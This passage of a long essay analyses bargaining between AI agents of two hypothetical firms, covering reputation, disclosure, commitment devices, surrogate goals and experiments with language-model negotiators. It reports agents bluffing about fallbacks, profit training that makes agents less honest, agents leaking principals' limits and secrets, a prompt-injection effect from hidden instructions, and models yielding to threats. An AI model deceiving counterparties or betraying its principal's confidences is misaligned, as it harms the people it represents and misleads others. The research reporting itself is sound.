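The Nash division gives Alder −17.5 and Birch 117.5. Suppose the payoffs in the original table are yearly rates and Birch can keep up the sabotage until there is a deal. Birch demands 117.5, while Alder insists on the ROSE division, which gives Alder 60 and Birch 40. Each year of waiting leaves Alder 82.5 worse off than giving in would, but leaves Birch only 5 worse off. If each company has a 1 percent chance of being truly stubborn, Abreu and Pearce's formulas imply that Alder gives in immediately almost 99 percent of the time.

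By the same formulas, Alder could avoid giving in at the start only if Birch believed Alder was at least 76 percent likely to be a genuine refuser. If Birch's own chance of being stubborn were one in a million, the threshold would still be about 43 percent. Abreu and Pearce's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that neither side is vastly more likely than the other to be stubborn. The result would not apply to an agent that could prove its policy, but merely announcing the policy would not be enough.

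The prediction also depends on which stubborn types are possible. They must include a type on each side that makes Nash's demand and carries out Nash's threat, and a stubborn party must truthfully announce its type at the start. In *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, Wolitzky (2011) extends the analysis by changing the assumptions about these types, and argues that such strong predictions about long relationships need additional assumptions. Abreu and Pearce, however, reach Nash's solution by another route in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, developing a suggestion Nash made about how to choose among equilibria.

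A safe exit would help Alder more than a reputation would. *Lecture 8* (2023), a set of lecture slides, explains that an ordinary party has no reason to imitate a stubborn one if the other side would rather take its outside option than give in. If Alder could leave with 10 and be safe from sabotage, it would never accept −17.5, so Birch would gain nothing by demanding 117.5. Alder might still accept a demand of 85, which would leave it with 15. In the original example, Alder has no such exit, because Birch can sabotage it whatever it does.

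### Brinkmanship and lines drawn in advance

*Brinkmanship* means creating a risk of disaster for both sides in order to get a better deal. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2025) explains it without any stubborn types. In every period, the proposer makes an offer and the vetoer accepts or vetoes it. The disaster in this model is a veto, which leaves both with nothing for that period. Each knows its own circumstances but not the other's. The proposer can make a low first offer to find out whether the vetoer is weak, meaning willing to accept little.

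A weak vetoer hesitates to accept an offer because accepting reveals its weakness and leads to worse offers later. Suppose it would accept 20 in a single deal, while the strongest type would need 60. There is a 25 percent chance that the proposer can offer 60, and such a proposer will do so in every later period if the vetoer refuses the first offer. If the vetoer accepts, it will get only 20 in each later period, which is 40 less. If it values all later periods together at three times the current one, refusing is worth 25 percent of 3 × 40, or 30. It will therefore accept only a first offer of at least 50.

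This is why Hwang expects brinkmanship to fail often. The proposer has to concede a great deal to a weak opponent in advance, and a stronger opponent refuses anyway. Only a proposer willing to take enough risk will try it, while a more cautious one makes an offer that every type of opponent will accept. Repeated dealings therefore give even an ordinary, calculating agent a reason to refuse. Whether rival developers' agents would behave this way depends partly on how much risk they have been taught to accept.

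The vetoer could try to hide its weakness by insisting on the same minimum whatever its type. Hwang shows that this fails if a proposer who cannot meet the minimum keeps repeating a lower offer, because a weak vetoer would eventually do better to take it. To hold itself to its position, the vetoer in an extended version of the model can announce a threshold before the talks and reject anything below it unread. For example, a union might send a negotiator with no authority to accept less than $10 an hour. The vetoer can withdraw the threshold but not lower it, since an employer who saw $10 become $9 would expect $8 next. The threshold can help the vetoer if the proposer can probably meet it.

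Alder could similarly instruct its agent to ignore any demand that would bring Birch's total above 40. That would protect Alder from an opportunist, but if sabotage really were worth 45 to Birch, the agent would ignore the one message that could have prevented the sabotage.

A fixed line works less well if Alder cannot see exactly how much Birch is taking. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2023) considers a party that claims part of a surplus and an opponent that sees the claim only roughly, as when a government cannot tell whether a rival's new base is civilian or military. The opponent must sometimes refuse, even if both sides know each other's preferences perfectly, because otherwise the claimant would take more than the entire surplus. In a single round, the claimant takes exactly the entire surplus, and the opponent refuses when the claim looks too large. If the opponent's estimate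 is typically off by 10 percent of the surplus, Wolitzky's formula implies that the opponent refuses about 4.5 percent of the time.

In repeated rounds, the opponent can deter large claims and keep a share of the surplus if both sides see the same evidence. It refuses whenever the evidence passes an agreed threshold, and if it ever fails to refuse, the two may enter permanent conflict. If only the opponent sees the evidence, a large class of strategies cannot deter the claimant from taking the whole surplus, because the claimant cannot tell when the opponent should have refused and so cannot punish it for failing to.

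## Making fallbacks verifiable and failed bargaining less costly

Alder would not have to guess at Birch's fallback if Birch could prove it. Suppose an auditor can certify what Birch would earn alone, and Birch can withhold the certificate but not fake it. If the companies split the gain equally, a type-70 Birch shows its certificate and gets 80. If Birch shows no certificate, Alder concludes that Birch is type 40 and offers it 65, so the talks never fail.

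### What silence tells the other side

Economists call this *unraveling*. With many types, the strongest gains most from proof and discloses first. The types that stay silent now look weaker on average, which gives the strongest of them a reason to disclose too, and so on down to the weakest. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews this result, which dates from the early 1980s, and the conditions under which it fails.

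Silence is harder to interpret if some parties cannot prove their fallbacks. If the auditor could certify only 60 percent of type-70 companies, there would be a two-in-seven chance that a silent Birch was type 70, in which case it would refuse an offer of 65.

Birch might also be selective with its evidence, running ten pilot projects and showing Alder only the best one. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a party that publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and reveal only the results it likes. If the other side is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the tester can run, and the tester would benefit from hiding some results, the tester does worse than if it could commit to running only the announced test.

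A player can steer a cautious opponent even by telling the truth. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), one player rates each move by its worst possible result. The other player truthfully commits to one of its own later choices, which rules out the worst result of one of the cautious player's moves. The cautious player switches to that move, and the other player's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

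A party may also stay silent because proving its fallback would expose something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries close to war over territory. Country 2 could show inspectors that its army is strong, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 could then profit from a sneak attack that it wouldn't risk if it had to guess. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it demands too much, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

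Birch could be in the same position. Suppose the audit would also reveal a flaw in its systems, and Birch would lose 15 if Alder exploited it. A type-70 Birch that proved its fallback would end with 65 instead of 80, so it would do better to stay silent and act alone.

### Who would agree to disclosure

A type-40 Birch would prefer that nobody could prove their fallback, because a fixed deal that satisfies both types gives it at least 70. The table compares two arrangements without disclosure and two with it, assuming the two types are equally likely.

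| Arrangement | Type-40 Birch | Type-70 Birch | Alder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low final offer, no disclosure | 40 | 70 | 35 | 10 |
| Fixed total of 70, no disclosure | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Disclosure, then equal split | 65 | 80 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Disclosure, then ROSE value | 40 | 70 | 45 | 0 |

Disclosure adds nothing to the total compared with the fixed deal. Alder would gain nothing by compensating a type-40 Birch for revealing its fallback, because under the ROSE value Birch would lose 30 and Alder would gain the same 30. Before learning its own type, Birch might agree to disclosure followed by an equal split, which is worth more than 70 to it on average, but not to disclosure followed by the ROSE value.

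The ROSE value therefore gives Birch no reason to bring proof to the talks, and being able to prove its fallback can even hurt it. Suppose type 40 has a probability of only 30 percent. If proof is impossible, Alder makes the safe offer of 70 to both types. If proof is possible, Alder may take silence as a sign that Birch is type 40 and offer it only 40. A type-70 Birch then shows its certificate and still gets 70, but a type-40 Birch gets 40 instead of 70. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which the other side would use the information to push a party down to its fallback, and finds that in some equilibria the party can end up worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

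Disclosure is more useful when the companies would not otherwise settle on a fixed deal. If Alder would otherwise make its low offer, a type-70 Birch saves a deal worth 20 by proving its type. There may also be no fixed deal available, as when the fallbacks are either 20 for Alder and 40 for Birch, or 10 for Alder and 85 for Birch. Proof would let the companies sign a different deal in each case.

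### Agents that disclose only to each other

Programs that can read each other's source code can make commitments that people find hard to make. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the players can both cooperate if they submit programs to play for them. Each program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

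DiGiovanni and Clifton apply this idea to private information. In their model, each party learns its type, then all parties simultaneously submit *commitment devices*. A party's device determines what the party does and which of the others it reveals its true type to. Both can depend on the devices the others submitted. The parties also see a shared random signal, so they can hold joint lotteries.

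DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that equilibria of this model can produce any achievable payoffs that give every type at least what it could secure if the others punished it as harshly as they could. In these equilibria, each party submits a device from an agreed set. If all the devices belong to the set, they reveal the parties' types to each other and carry out the agreed plan. If one party submits something different, the others reveal nothing to it and carry out the harshest punishment.

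An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covers devices that cannot reveal types. Those devices must rely on what each party reports, so the payoffs must also be incentive compatible. Verified disclosure removes that condition, and with it the obstacle in van Damme and Lang's theorem on hidden fallbacks. In the war example, country 2's device would admit inspectors only if country 1's device ruled out a sneak attack.

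Birch's device could similarly reveal its fallback only to a device that pays 20 to a type-40 Birch, pays 50 to a type-70 Birch, and does not exploit any flaws. The companies could then reach the ROSE payoffs without failed talks, which is impossible if Alder has only Birch's unverified claim about its fallback.

However, the theorem gives Alder almost no protection from threats, because it guarantees Alder only its maximin payoff of −100. Both the ROSE payoffs and the coco payoffs of −17.5 and 117.5 meet the theorem's conditions, so the agents still have to agree on which division they want.

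Devices that recognize only an agreed set of programs would reject a slightly different program that behaves the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a program that simulates the other side's program to see whether it would disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so at each level of simulation there is a small probability that the program discloses and cooperates without checking. The shared signal makes both programs do this at the same time. A cheat can exploit the unchecked cases, but the average gain is small. If the probability is 1 percent and no company can get more than 100, the gain is at most about 2 on average.

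DiGiovanni and Clifton present all this as an ideal that neither current AI systems nor human institutions can meet. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so agents that rival developers have trained separately may not be able to read each other's. The developers would probably have to coordinate beforehand.

### Showing secrets inside secure hardware

A rival that can read an agent's full code can also read the secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what their commitment devices allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

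In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) develop a commercial version using *trusted execution environments*, protected parts of a processor that can keep data secret even while programs use it. In their model, an inventor must show an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could earn 40 without it. With no protection, the inventor shows nothing and keeps the 40. With the hardware, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, which has a fixed budget. The two agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the price is 70 and each side gains 30. If both accept, the invention and the money change hands at the same time. If either refuses, the hardware deletes everything.

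In this model, the inventor's fallback is a known fraction of the invention's value, so showing the invention also proves the fallback. The arrangement can still work if the agents make some mistakes, because the budget limits how much the buyer can overpay and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low.

The hardware may fail. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among providers so that several would have to collude to steal it. By their threshold formula, a secret worth up to $210 million is safe if three providers would have to collude, each breach has a 50% chance of detection, and the penalty is $10 million. An inventor with a more valuable secret should show only part of it. A leading laboratory's secrets could easily be worth more than such a limit.

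An alternative is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes one claim without revealing anything else. However, the other side has to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who sees proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, and then discovers he has bought an elephant. Birch could likewise prove that it expects high revenue from acting alone without disclosing a lawsuit that would stop the project. Proving a claim can also give away valuable information, since a rival that learns a method works knows where to direct its own research.

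The terms of the deal may also reveal the secret. If Birch gets 80 instead of 65 under an equal split, Alder's managers can work out Birch's fallback without seeing the evidence. They can't do this if the terms are the same whatever Birch's fallback is.

### What inspection cannot show

Birch's fallback is only a forecast. Secure hardware can confirm the contracts, accounts and code behind it, but not the forecast itself. Two honest auditors might value the same project at 40 and 70.

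Future intentions are even harder to verify. An inspection might show that Birch's agent has no instruction to commit sabotage, but Birch's managers could give that instruction or replace the agent afterwards. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention the related difficulty of demonstrating that the code an agent has shared is the code that governs its behaviour.

Birch can also show a weapon to prove that it has one, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has no others. Under the ROSE value, this matters mainly for conditional threats.

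### Making a clash of demands less harmful

If the agents cannot prove their fallbacks or agree on what is fair, they may still be able to reduce the damage when talks fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers principals who send representatives to play a game for them but cannot predict how they will play it. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the representatives' game that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the original game would.

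In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can demand the desert and back the demand with an army, or hold back and use the army to guard its own borders. If both make demands, the countries go to war and each gets −5. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one country left its army at home, it would be invaded, so both commissions arm by default.

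The countries can improve on this by telling their commissions to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −5. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −5.

The argument depends on representatives never choosing an option when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and on their playing games with the same structure in the same way. It requires no assumption about how often they will clash. In the longer version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which only one side has to change its representative's instructions.

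### A harmless target for Birch's threat

A *surrogate goal* is something harmless that an agent learns to care about, so that opponents will threaten it instead of something the agent's principal values. Suppose Alder trains its agent to consider the destruction of a worthless archive exactly as bad as sabotage. Birch can act alone and also destroy the archive, losing 4, which is slightly less than the 5 it loses by committing sabotage.

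| If talks fail, Birch | Alder gets | Alder's agent acts as if Alder got | Birch gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits sabotage | −100 | −100 | 35 |
| Destroys the archive | 10 | −100 | 36 |

Birch demands a total of 117.5, and Alder's agent gives in half the time, whichever threat Birch makes. If Birch threatens sabotage, Alder gets −58.75 on average and Birch gets 76.25. If Birch threatens the archive instead, Alder's average rises to −3.75 and Birch's to 76.75. However often the agent gives in, neither company does worse under the archive threat than under the sabotage threat, provided that the agent gives in equally often to both.

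According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the agent doesn't need to acquire a new value if it follows a policy of conceding to the harmless threat as often as it would have conceded to the real one.

A surrogate goal does not protect Alder's share of the deal. Alder still ends with −17.5 whenever its agent gives in, compared with 60 under the ROSE value. The surrogate goal also slightly strengthens Birch's incentive to make the threat, because Birch now loses 4 instead of 5 when Alder refuses. The threat is worth making if Alder gives in more than about 5 percent of the time, down from 6 percent. A smaller difference between the two losses would reduce this effect. A surrogate goal also doesn't help against an honest fallback, because if sabotage were really worth 45 to Birch, it would have no interest in the archive.

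Another problem is that the arrangement works only if Alder's agent bargains as though losing the archive were a real loss, and Alder's managers know the archive is worthless. They would rather lose it and keep 10 than give in and end with −17.5. If they told the agent to refuse every time, Birch would get only 36 and would go back to threatening sabotage.

The Center expects parties to join a safe Pareto improvement only if this does not encourage the other side to demand more. It is considering a weaker version of this condition, in which an agent's demands must not depend on whether its opponent takes part, and a stricter one, in which they must not depend on whether the agent expects its opponent to take part. The stricter version might require developers to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining decisions, so that whoever sets the demands has something to lose if a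 threat is carried out.

### A guaranteed minimum when demands clash

Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach leaves open how the parties would choose among several possible improvements and whether each would want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses both questions for agents that submit programs able to read each other. Each agent is uncertain which program the other will submit, and chooses its own based on which ones it thinks are likely.

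In one of their examples, two assistants have to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it believes the other will probably yield.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation procedure for such cases:

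1. Each program contains a default program, and both sides work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
2. Each side names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both principals. This set can depend on the other side's program.
3. If the sets overlap, a shared rule selects an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one principal without hurting the other, unless it goes outside the overlap.
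4. If the sets do not overlap, the default result stands.

In the scheduling example, both assistants can safely include the third slot. It gives the opponent only 1, the same as it would have got by giving in completely, so the offer does not reward stubbornness. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to this point. If both are willing, neither principal gets less than its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least.

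An agent might not want to offer more than the guaranteed minimum, for fear of encouraging higher demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents can have beliefs that keep them at this minimum, even if a better outcome is available to both.

Suppose again that Alder and Birch have only the project's 100 to divide and that no agreement can leave either with less than 0. Birch has bound its agent to commit sabotage unless Birch gets all 100, and Alder has bound its agent to refuse that demand. Without renegotiation, Alder ends with −100 and Birch with 35. With renegotiation, Alder would get at least 0 and Birch at least 35. But if Alder could borrow without limit, it would have no lowest efficient payoff, and the guarantee would be worthless.

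The proof assumes that both agents know all the payoffs, including each other's fallbacks, but are uncertain about each other's programs. If Birch's fallback is hidden, Alder's agent may not be able to tell which outcomes would improve on it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a plain-language account of the result, calls an extension to private information straightforward, but the paper itself leaves it to future work.

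The agents must also submit their programs simultaneously, be able to read each other's perfectly, and be certain that opponents will not punish a willingness to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk has doubts about this last assumption. An agent that stays out of the procedure might bargain harder against any opponent that seems likely to take part. And an opponent that is sure of the guaranteed minimum risks little by making more aggressive demands during the renegotiation.

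Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* derives safe Pareto improvements from promises that the other side can check afterwards. This less demanding kind of commitment might suit companies that would not let a rival read their agents' code.

### Commitments that come too early

In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement. Its main worry is that an AI or its developers will first make a commitment that rules them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misaligned AI, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a conflict had left nobody to ask. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans.

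Delaying all commitments would not solve the problem, because surrogate goals may work only if they come before other bargaining commitments. An agent that waits too long might find that its opponent has already committed and no longer has a reason to join. The Center also warns that training AIs to be cautious about commitments could delay the useful ones. It has therefore chosen to look for narrow, unambiguous mistakes, and plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. So far it has only informal evidence that current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even with plenty of background material.

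## What language-model negotiators do with private fallbacks and threats

Researchers have begun to test how language models bargain when one side knows something the other doesn't. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the agents often misled each other about their fallbacks but gained little from it, and some told their opponent the worst terms they would accept.

### A buyer that hides its demand

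*When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares language models with ideal bargainers. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree.

The study does not test hidden fallbacks directly, because both sides know the fallbacks are zero. But a buyer with high demand gains more from a deal and does better if the seller thinks it gains less, just as a type-40 Birch does better if Alder thinks it is type 70.

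The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each party always makes its best move given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs correctly as it sees what the other does. Such equilibria are hard to compute. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) presents a general algorithm for two-player games. The algorithm computes the players' strategies, so the results concern ideal players, not language models.

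The supply-chain study ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time, and their contracts achieved 95.4 percent of the largest possible joint profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and each round of delay reduced the value of a deal. After that loss, the agents kept 66 percent of the maximum, while ideal bargainers would have kept 96 percent.

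Much of the delay came from sellers. In equilibrium, a seller that moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer replies with a counteroffer. This reveals the buyer's type by the second round. Models playing the seller instead proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand. Buyers that moved first followed the theory more closely. They asked for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, which revealed their type immediately.

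High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in about 14 percent of their turns, according to a classification of their reasoning. But they did this least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts they would do it most.

The agents also divided the profit more equally than ideal bargainers would. When a round of waiting cost the buyer 60 percent of its profit and the seller only 10 percent, the buyer should have received about 13 percent of the total. It received 40 percent. With the costs reversed, it received 71 percent instead of 91. A developer in a strong position therefore cannot count on its agent to exploit that position fully.

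Weaker models sometimes took part in deals that would lose money, even though both agents had instructions to refuse them. The rate was 19.2 percent for the weakest model from each company, and 36 percent for GPT-4o-mini. It was 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the strongest models. Bargaining theory assumes that no party accepts less than its fallback, but someone would have to check this separately for an agent built on an older model.

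### Bluffing about an alternative

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) is a closer match to the hidden version of Alder and Birch. Its agents haggle over groceries and other cheap goods that each could also trade on the open market. A buyer that can get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2 will pay this seller no more than $2, so the market price is its fallback.

In each of up to six rounds, both agents name a price and send a message. They trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Five models each played both sides of 320 negotiations. In some negotiations both agents knew both fallbacks, and in others one or both knew only the range the other's fallback lay in.

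A deal was always possible. For rice, the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have been acceptable to every pair, much as a fixed total of 70 is acceptable to both types of Birch. The agents had no such rule, but they still reached a deal at least 97.5 percent of the time under every condition.

Theory predicts that an agent that knows both fallbacks will take most of the gain from an opponent that knows only its own. The opposite happened with all five models:

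| Model on both sides | Buyer's share when only the seller knows both fallbacks | Seller's share when only the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed agent conceded towards it. When both agents were fully informed, they split the gain roughly equally. If Alder's and Birch's agents behaved like this, Alder would benefit from not knowing Birch's fallback, and Birch would gain by proving its fallback, even a weak one. Disclosure theory predicts the opposite of both effects for a type-40 Birch.

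The informed agents did try to use what they knew. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95, about 51 percent more, as a "fair price". GPT-5.2 rated the informed agents' honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the opponent at their own expense. The five models' averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, where 1 means misleading but technically true. On a similar scale for trust, the uninformed agents scored slightly above the midpoint. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, which is a reason for some caution about the scores.

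Bluffing did not help agents in these negotiations, but it may help agents with more training. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximize profit, the agents got better deals and became less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller, and the two sides got less in total than untrained agents did. Rival developers would have an obvious reason to train their agents this way, so the high deal rates of ordinary models may not last.

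Under full information, the agreed prices were on average within 7 percent of the total gain of the Nash solution. Neither agent could hurt the other, and in a pure bargaining problem over money, Nash's solution and the ROSE approach give the same price, so this result doesn't show that language models choose Nash's solution over ROSE.

### Telling the opponent the limit

A bluff requires an agent to keep its real fallback secret. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that developers have mostly built assistants to help the person they are talking to. A negotiating agent talks to its principal's opponent, so helping that opponent can be disloyal to the principal.

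*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens. In 1,435 test scenarios, 17 open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated principal. Each had a limit it must not go below, and some also had facts or documents to protect. The opponent followed a fixed program. If the agent revealed its limit, the program offered exactly that amount and refused to improve on it.

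The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Told the opponent its limit | Accepted less than its limit | Gave up a secret when the opponent probed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 3% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33% | 5% | 21% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 48% | 1% | 27% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 80% | 3% | 56% |

Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. They seem to have treated the limit as an instruction about what to accept, but not as something to hide.

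Even the most careful model could give away how little it would accept while trying to sound firm. An internet provider offered its customer a credit of $140. The customer's agent, built on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, asked for $165 but added that she would have to file a formal complaint if they could not agree on at least $145. This told the provider that $145 would be enough to avoid the complaint, and they settled at that amount.

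Most leaks happened without clever questioning. An opponent that probed for secrets raised the share of negotiations with any breach of duty by only 4 percentage points compared with a cooperative opponent, and the share in which the agent revealed its limit by 1 point. Breaches rose by 16 points when the opponent's message contained hidden text posing as an instruction to the agent.

To measure the effect of a leak, Liu added a sentence stating the limit to the first message from two of the models. Where both versions ended in a deal and the agent had not already leaked, the added sentence reduced the principal's gain by 30 to 32 percent of what a faithful agent could have achieved. The fixed program exploits leaks more aggressively than current language models do, so the loss against a real opponent may be smaller. However, Liu did not count what an opponent could infer from the pattern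 of an agent's offers.

How much a leak would hurt Birch depends on the bargaining solution. Under a fixed total of 70, a type-40 Birch gets 30 more than its fallback, and a leak could tempt Alder to reopen the terms. Under the ROSE value, Birch gets only its fallback, so it would lose nothing from a leak.

The agents had trouble with other instructions too. In 30 percent of the scenarios, the principal raised its minimum during the talks, and 13 percent of the agreements that followed met the old minimum but not the new one. Across all the models, 48 percent of agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The best model handled 75 percent of the scenarios correctly and without a breach, while a simple rule-based program, written with some inside knowledge of the test, did so in 92 percent.

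Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Instructions taken from Li and Shi's work reduced breaches but cut the share of talks that ended in a deal from 59 to 26 percent. A software check on binding moves stopped nearly all unauthorized agreements but did nothing about leaks, because it did not check the messages. The study covers models of at most 120 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off or set low. Stronger commercial models may keep secrets better, although size made no clear difference within the two model families Liu compared.

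### Better models and tougher instructions

A developer can also try to gain an advantage by using a stronger model. Anthropic tested this in Project Deal by secretly running three more versions of its employee market alongside the real one. In two of them, each employee's agent was equally likely to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. One seller's agent sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

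The employees did not seem to notice, and rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A developer might likewise not notice from individual deals that its agent regularly loses to a rival's, especially if it cannot observe what the rival would have accepted.

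Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, nearly all of it because they asked for higher prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) found larger effects of style in a competition between prompts people had written for negotiating agents. The competition involved 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Warm agents did better overall, partly because warmth affected how often they reached a deal. Dominant agents claimed more within the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes.

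Numbers in the instructions may matter more than tone. In the supply-chain study, the main influence on who gained was the delay cost the prompt gave each side. The experiment's main factors together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share, and delay cost accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation. A firm could therefore give its own agent a false delay cost. For five of the nine models, a patient buyer would have earned more on average if its agent had been told the buyer was less patient. In these tests, however, the opponent always saw the same number and accepted it, which a rival developer would have little reason to do.

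### Yielding to threats

None of the experiments described so far gave an agent the means to harm its opponent. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models of the same period to study threats. In each of 101 scenarios, someone makes a demand and threatens harm if the target refuses, and the model decides whether to give in. For example, a fraudulent company might threaten to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory.

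In preliminary tests, some models never seemed to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, such as a rival's threat to waste $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models' training texts contain few pointless threats. When someone in a story threatens to do something odd, the victim usually has a reason to mind.

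The researchers then changed the instructions until the models gave in to some threats but not others, so the final rates are weak evidence of how an agent would behave by default. But the early results matter for the refusal policies Alder might adopt. Sabotage is worth threatening if Alder gives in more than about 6 percent of the time, and a model whose answer depends so much on the wording of its instructions could easily give in more or less often than that. Yudkowsky's graded rule would also require an agent to weigh the threatener's payoffs, and an agent that yields to harmless threats isn't even weighing the harm.

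The main purpose of the experiment was to give the models a surrogate goal, so that they would respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat against their principal. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, no one had tested surrogate goals or other safe Pareto improvements experimentally before. They compared three main approaches:

- A *simple prompt* explained the idea and asked the model to follow it.
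- *Fine-tuning* trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which the response to the harmless threat matched its usual response to the harmful one.
- A *three-step procedure* asked the model whether the message contained a threat to burn money, then had it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and finally asked for a response to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, with the three-step procedure a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' decisions by about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for fine-tuning.

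An agent may refuse more readily if it knows the threatened loss is harmless, as with Alder's worthless archive. The fresh conversation in the third step addresses this problem because the model sees only the rewritten threat and so has no reason to treat it differently from the original. However, the experiment had no live opponent, so it tested whether the target responds the same way to both threats, not whether a threatener would switch to the harmless one.

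The models also did not have to decide whether an announced action was a threat or an honest fallback. Researchers reading the messages may struggle to tell, too. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) classifies what bargaining agents say to each other, and counts a mention of the fallback as a threat only when the agent uses it as leverage to make the other side change. By this rule, "Pay me at least 20 or I shall act alone" would be a threat, even though acting alone is Birch's honest fallback. A rule based on wording therefore cannot separate a threat from an honest fallback.

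### Agents from different companies

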